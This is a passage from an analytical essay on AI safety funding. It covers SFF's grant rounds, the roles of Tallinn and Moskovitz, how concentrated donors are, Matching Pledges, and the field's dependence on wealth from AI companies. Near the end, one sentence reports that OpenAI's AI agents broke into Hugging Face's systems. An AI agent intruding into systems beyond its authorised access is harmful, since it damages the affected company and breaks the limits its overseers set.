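About 14% of the Freedom Track's money went to MIRI, the Foundation for American Innovation and Lightcone, compared with 11% of the Main Track's, so the Freedom Track was not mainly a way to support groups that had lost funding. It supplied nearly all of MIRI's recommendation and almost half of the Foundation for American Innovation's, but only $26,000 of Lightcone's. Its other large recommendations included $1 million for PIBBSS, a research program that brings scientists from other fields into AI safety, and $749,000 for RAND.

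Tallinn may also have had more money to give, because he was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, whose value rose sharply in these years. But SFF's announcements do not discuss his finances, and wealth alone would not explain why the total fell in 2025. His trust in particular Recommenders explains the pattern of grants in the 2025 round better than his wealth or Good Ventures' withdrawal does. The withdrawal explains some individual grants, especially Lightcone's in 2024.

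### The 2026 rounds

SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, including $14–28 million in the main round. SFF reports that the main round alone came to $63.64 million. Its initial announcement named Tallinn as the only Funder, but the final list also includes Dustin Moskovitz.

For most recipients, SFF lists one amount from Tallinn and one from Moskovitz. If the second amount is always Moskovitz's, he supplied about $29 million and Tallinn about $34 million, including $9 million in Matching Pledges. Tallinn's total was almost the same as in 2025, so nearly all of the main round's growth came from Moskovitz, whose foundation had supposedly left the funding gap.

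Moskovitz's largest grant was $3,011,000 to Lightcone, more than the yearly amount Open Philanthropy had recommended for it in 2022. Tallinn gave Lightcone $178,000 and a pledge of $493,000. Moskovitz also gave $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation and $94,000 to Non-Trivial, so he funded groups in three of the four categories on Todd's list. Neither man gave MIRI anything for its own work, and CFAR received only $5,000, from Tallinn.

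SFF names Moskovitz personally, not Good Ventures, and does not say why he joined the round. His joining is a striking change from his stance in 2024, but it does not mean he deferred to the Recommenders on every grant, because Funders can adjust the final amounts.

The main round also included two grants related to animals: $111,000 for the Earth Species Project, which studies animal communication, and $457,000 for Compassion in Machine Learning, by then renamed Compassion Aligned Machine Learning. SFF planned to distribute another $2–4 million in its separate animal welfare round and expected to announce the results by the end of November 2026. SFF's list of grants does not yet include any from that round.

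## Did AI safety come to depend less on a few donors?

AI safety philanthropy probably became less concentrated between 2025 and 2026, but mostly because donors other than Tallinn gave more. Estimates from mid-2026 suggested that Coefficient Giving's share of funding was falling from about 74% to 56%. That drop doesn't help groups that Coefficient Giving refuses to support, and it helps little if the other donors would all lose their money at the same time.

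### Todd's estimates

Todd's December 2024 figures on AI safety funding were guesses based on what he had seen as one of SFF's Recommenders. He thought that Good Ventures supplied over half of the field's philanthropic money and often provided 80% of the budget of a group it was willing to fund. He called this an extreme degree of centralisation. He estimated that groups outside Good Ventures' scope could reach only about 25% of the available money and had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round.

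Todd applied the last two estimates to both of his lists, so they include groups Good Ventures had never funded as well as those it had just dropped. He also expected new donors to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

Funding can become less concentrated across the field even as it becomes more concentrated for the excluded groups. Suppose AI safety receives $100, with $75 from one large donor, $15 from Tallinn and $10 from everybody else. The large donor then stops funding certain groups but spends the same amount on others, and Tallinn responds by doubling his giving.

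| Hypothetical | Large donor's share of the field | Money open to the excluded groups | Largest donor's share of that money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exclusion | 75% | $100 | 75% (large donor) |
| After the exclusion | 75% | $25 | 60% (Tallinn) |
| After Tallinn doubles his giving | 65% | $40 | 75% (Tallinn) |

Tallinn's extra money makes the field's funding less concentrated, and the excluded groups are better off with access to $40 than to $25. But they now depend on him exactly as much as they once depended on the large donor. Even if SFF had filled the whole gap, as the common account holds, these groups would still have depended on a single donor.

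Lightcone has since switched back to Moskovitz, who appears to have supplied about four fifths of the funding SFF lists for it in the 2026 main round.

### Who centralised the funding?

Habryka largely blamed Open Philanthropy for the field's dependence on one source of funding. In the June 2024 comments, he said he had worked for years on projects to bring in other donors, notably SFF and Lightspeed Grants. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund these projects and had repeatedly discouraged him from working on them, mostly in casual conversations with its staff. Lightspeed was meant to give donors besides Tallinn an easy way to distribute money. Habryka said he stopped working on it largely because Open Philanthropy ended its support for everything Lightcone did outside LessWrong.

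One commenter was surprised that Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for this. The commenter argued that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for the grantmaking system because he already wanted to give away large sums. If Open Philanthropy had paid, the commenter said, the result would have looked more like a program for regranting its own money, which it could later have withdrawn. Habryka replied that he had asked only for development and running costs, not for money to regrant. He conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave this to Tallinn, and said the discouragement had done more damage than the refusal.

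Lightspeed's results in 2023 fit the commenter's view fairly well, since Tallinn was still its largest Funder. But Habryka had stopped running Lightspeed by mid-2024, so nobody knows whether other large donors would have joined.

Moskovitz said he and Habryka both wanted more donors for these causes, and he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded Habryka from finding them. He accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time and energy. When FTX began funding similar work, he had taken it as a sign that more donors would follow, but he no longer believed this after FTX collapsed in 2022. In his post announcing the cuts, Berger also called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, and said more donors would reduce the demands on Good Ventures.

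Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed more about the remedy. Moskovitz wanted Open Philanthropy to attract enough other donors that he would be one of several important ones. He argued that his power came from the lack of alternatives rather than from formal control, and offered to leave the board or accept a smaller share of its votes. Habryka doubted that a new donor could trust Open Philanthropy's staff to ignore Moskovitz's preferences. He thought that if a donor arrived with more than about $200 million, some of the staff should leave and set up a separate organisation.

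Moskovitz answered that separate institutions had not protected him before. FTX had its own foundation, yet outsiders still saw Moskovitz as a follower of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Another commenter was more optimistic about Open Philanthropy, arguing that many think tanks start with one funder and gradually gain their own reputation.

Bankman-Fried's case also supports the objection that having more donors leaves nobody able to stop a project that would damage the whole field's reputation. A commenter made a related point, asking why Open Philanthropy would want somebody else in the same movement to fund work it avoided for reputational reasons, since critics would attack the movement just as hard.

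Having more independent funders makes it more likely that a harmful project gets money. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving such a project, the chance that at least one of five approves it is 41%. SFF favors projects that individual evaluators are enthusiastic about, which increases the number of people who can make this mistake.

However, the same arithmetic applies to good projects that most funders wrongly reject, and Todd and Habryka were worried about these projects. A single dominant funder can prevent some embarrassments only by also deciding which unusual ideas are considered. One funder's caution also didn't restrain Bankman-Fried, who had his own money. On balance, the objection is a better argument for sharing information about risky applicants among funders than for keeping the number of funders small.

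### What Matching Pledges could achieve

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tried to reduce AI safety's dependence on a few donors through Matching Pledges, which it offered to 29 recipients in 2025. Excluding Speculation Grants that became pledges, five groups accounted for more than half of the pledged money: MIRI, PIBBSS, Palisade Research, FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

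The matching rate determines how much a pledge can reduce dependence on Tallinn. At 25 cents per outside dollar, he supplies 20% of the combined money. At one-to-one he supplies half, and at $4 per outside dollar he supplies 80%, the share Todd considered extreme when it came from Good Ventures. A group with a rate above one-to-one can therefore claim its whole pledge and still get most of the combined money from Tallinn.

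Recipients would have to raise between $2.4 million and $39 million from other donors to claim the full $9.7 million in pledges, depending on the matching rates they chose. Even $39 million is less than a tenth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, so the pledges could matter a great deal to individual groups without changing the field much.

SFF's announcement doesn't show how much recipients later claimed or whether the outside donations were new. If a donor already planned to give Lightcone $10,000, the gift helps Lightcone claim its pledge but doesn't increase its income from other people. A donor who moves $10,000 from one AI safety group to another adds no money to the field. Lightcone was already running large public appeals, so it is especially hard to tell how much of what it raised was due to the pledge. Testing whether pledges attract new money would require comparing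 groups that had them with similar groups that did not, and tracking donors' total giving. Matching Pledges could plausibly reduce dependence on a few donors, but there are no published results yet.

### The field in 2026

Coefficient's early success with other donors was mostly outside AI safety. According to Berger, its main achievement with them in 2024 was a $104 million fund to fight lead poisoning, with contributions from Good Ventures, the Gates Foundation and several others. Coefficient also advised dozens of individual donors on tens of millions of dollars in grants. Berger stressed that these partners cared about different causes and that their money was not interchangeable. A donor who joined to fight lead poisoning would not replace Good Ventures in AI safety.

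The most complete recent figures on AI safety funding come from the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of its numbers are best guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. The table leaves out two small funds with only one figure each.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected 2026, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
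| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 74% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 6% | 100 | 6% |
| SFF | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Others | 16 | 3% | 50 | 3% |
| **Total** | **541** | | **1,780** | |

AI safety funding was less concentrated in 2026 than in 2025, as measured by the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each funder's share. Dividing one by the index gives the number of equally sized funders that would produce the same concentration. This number rose from 1.8 in 2025 to 2.6 in 2026. If Coefficient had left, the remaining funders would have had to give almost four times as much to maintain the 2025 total and 2.3 times as much to maintain the 2026 total.

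This improvement depends heavily on two estimates. The figure for Longview assumes that it would move another $177 million in the second half of 2026, as much as it had added by June. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is a guess at how much of its planned $1 billion will go to AI safety. The Foundation has announced $130 million in grants so far. If it gave nothing and Longview stopped in June, Coefficient's share would be 74%, the same as in 2025.

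SFF contributed little to the change in AI safety's dependence on a few donors. Its main round was about twice as large as the bulletin expected, but most of the difference appears to have come from Moskovitz's money. Tallinn's own share of the field's funding fell from about 6% to 2%.

The figures also count the organisations that distribute money, not the donors who supply it. Lightcone Commons, a grant program that Habryka announced in 2026, uses the S-Process, with four rounds planned each year, and is expected to distribute $20 million in 2026. But its initial money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, so it gives applicants another place to apply without adding many new donors. The $400 million for Coefficient may include money from donors besides Good Ventures, and the bulletin does not separate them.

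For the groups on Todd's lists, the kind of work a new funder supports matters more than the funder's size. Funders other than Coefficient supplied 26% of the 2025 total, very close to Todd's guess about the money open to excluded groups. SFF accounted for a quarter of that 26%, far below the 60% in the hypothetical example. But these comparisons assume that every other funder would consider an application from Lightcone or MIRI, which is unlikely.

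Digital minds research has gained the most obvious alternative funders. Longview has a fund for it, and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, supports work on the welfare of AI systems. Think tanks outside the United States can also apply to *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a new call for proposals that Astralis Foundation runs with Macroscopic. It offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The OpenAI Foundation's program is broader than most AI safety funding, since it also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

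Few people decide where this money goes. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and that this will soon exceed $1 billion. A later count in the bulletin lists 70 staff working on AI safety at Coefficient and two at the OpenAI Foundation. If these numbers are right, the Foundation would give about $125 million per staff member, compared with about $14 million at Coefficient.

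The shortage of grantmakers also limits how fast newer donors can reduce Coefficient's share. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money might take years to spend. Many of the field's best-known organisations can still depend on one donor even after several other large donors arrive. 80,000 Hours, which encourages readers to consider grantmaking jobs, discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder.

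### Fortunes tied to AI companies

Most of the expected new money comes from the companies whose work the field is trying to make safe. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and at that price the promised portion is worth $112 billion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If they gave 1% of that to AI safety in a year, they would give the field more than Coefficient does.

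Little of this money has arrived yet. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company matches employees' gifts of shares and that about half of employees take part in matching. Neither article reports how much goes to AI safety.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (Gamboa, 2026) reported that shareholders would still have to approve the plan after the listing. Even if they approve it, the fund may do little for independent safety groups. Anthropic says it will continue its safety research in-house, and has named AI's effects on workers as one possible use for the fund.

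Some areas that Good Ventures dropped could benefit from this new wealth. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, with midsize donors playing an especially large role. He had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. He also thought effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

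Even many Anthropic donors would still share one source of wealth. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed to AI, along with the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation. One commenter cited an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and would have guessed higher if anything.

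Suppose two donors each give $50 million a year, and each has a 10% chance of losing 80% of their wealth and cutting their giving in proportion. If their fortunes are independent, there is a 1% chance that both cut back and total giving falls to $20 million. If both fortunes depend on the same company, that chance is 10%. Expected giving is $92 million and the Herfindahl index is the same in both cases, so neither measure reflects the higher risk of both donors cutting back at once.

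Both men invested early in Anthropic, though Moskovitz also made a fortune from Facebook. Neither has published a breakdown of his wealth, so it is unclear how much of it depends on Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. That addresses a conflict of interest, but if the non-profit still holds the shares, the money available for grants will rise and fall with Anthropic's value.

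Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes a similar argument about independent scrutiny. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in the non-profit Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan worries that the budgets of such groups increasingly depend on the value of the companies they examine. Berger has projected that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

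Another person who replied to Chen suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress had slowed. That is reasonable if the whole industry falters, but Chen pointed out that a government might instead shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival's AI. Several of the field's largest donors could then lose much of their money while the work they funded stayed just as urgent.
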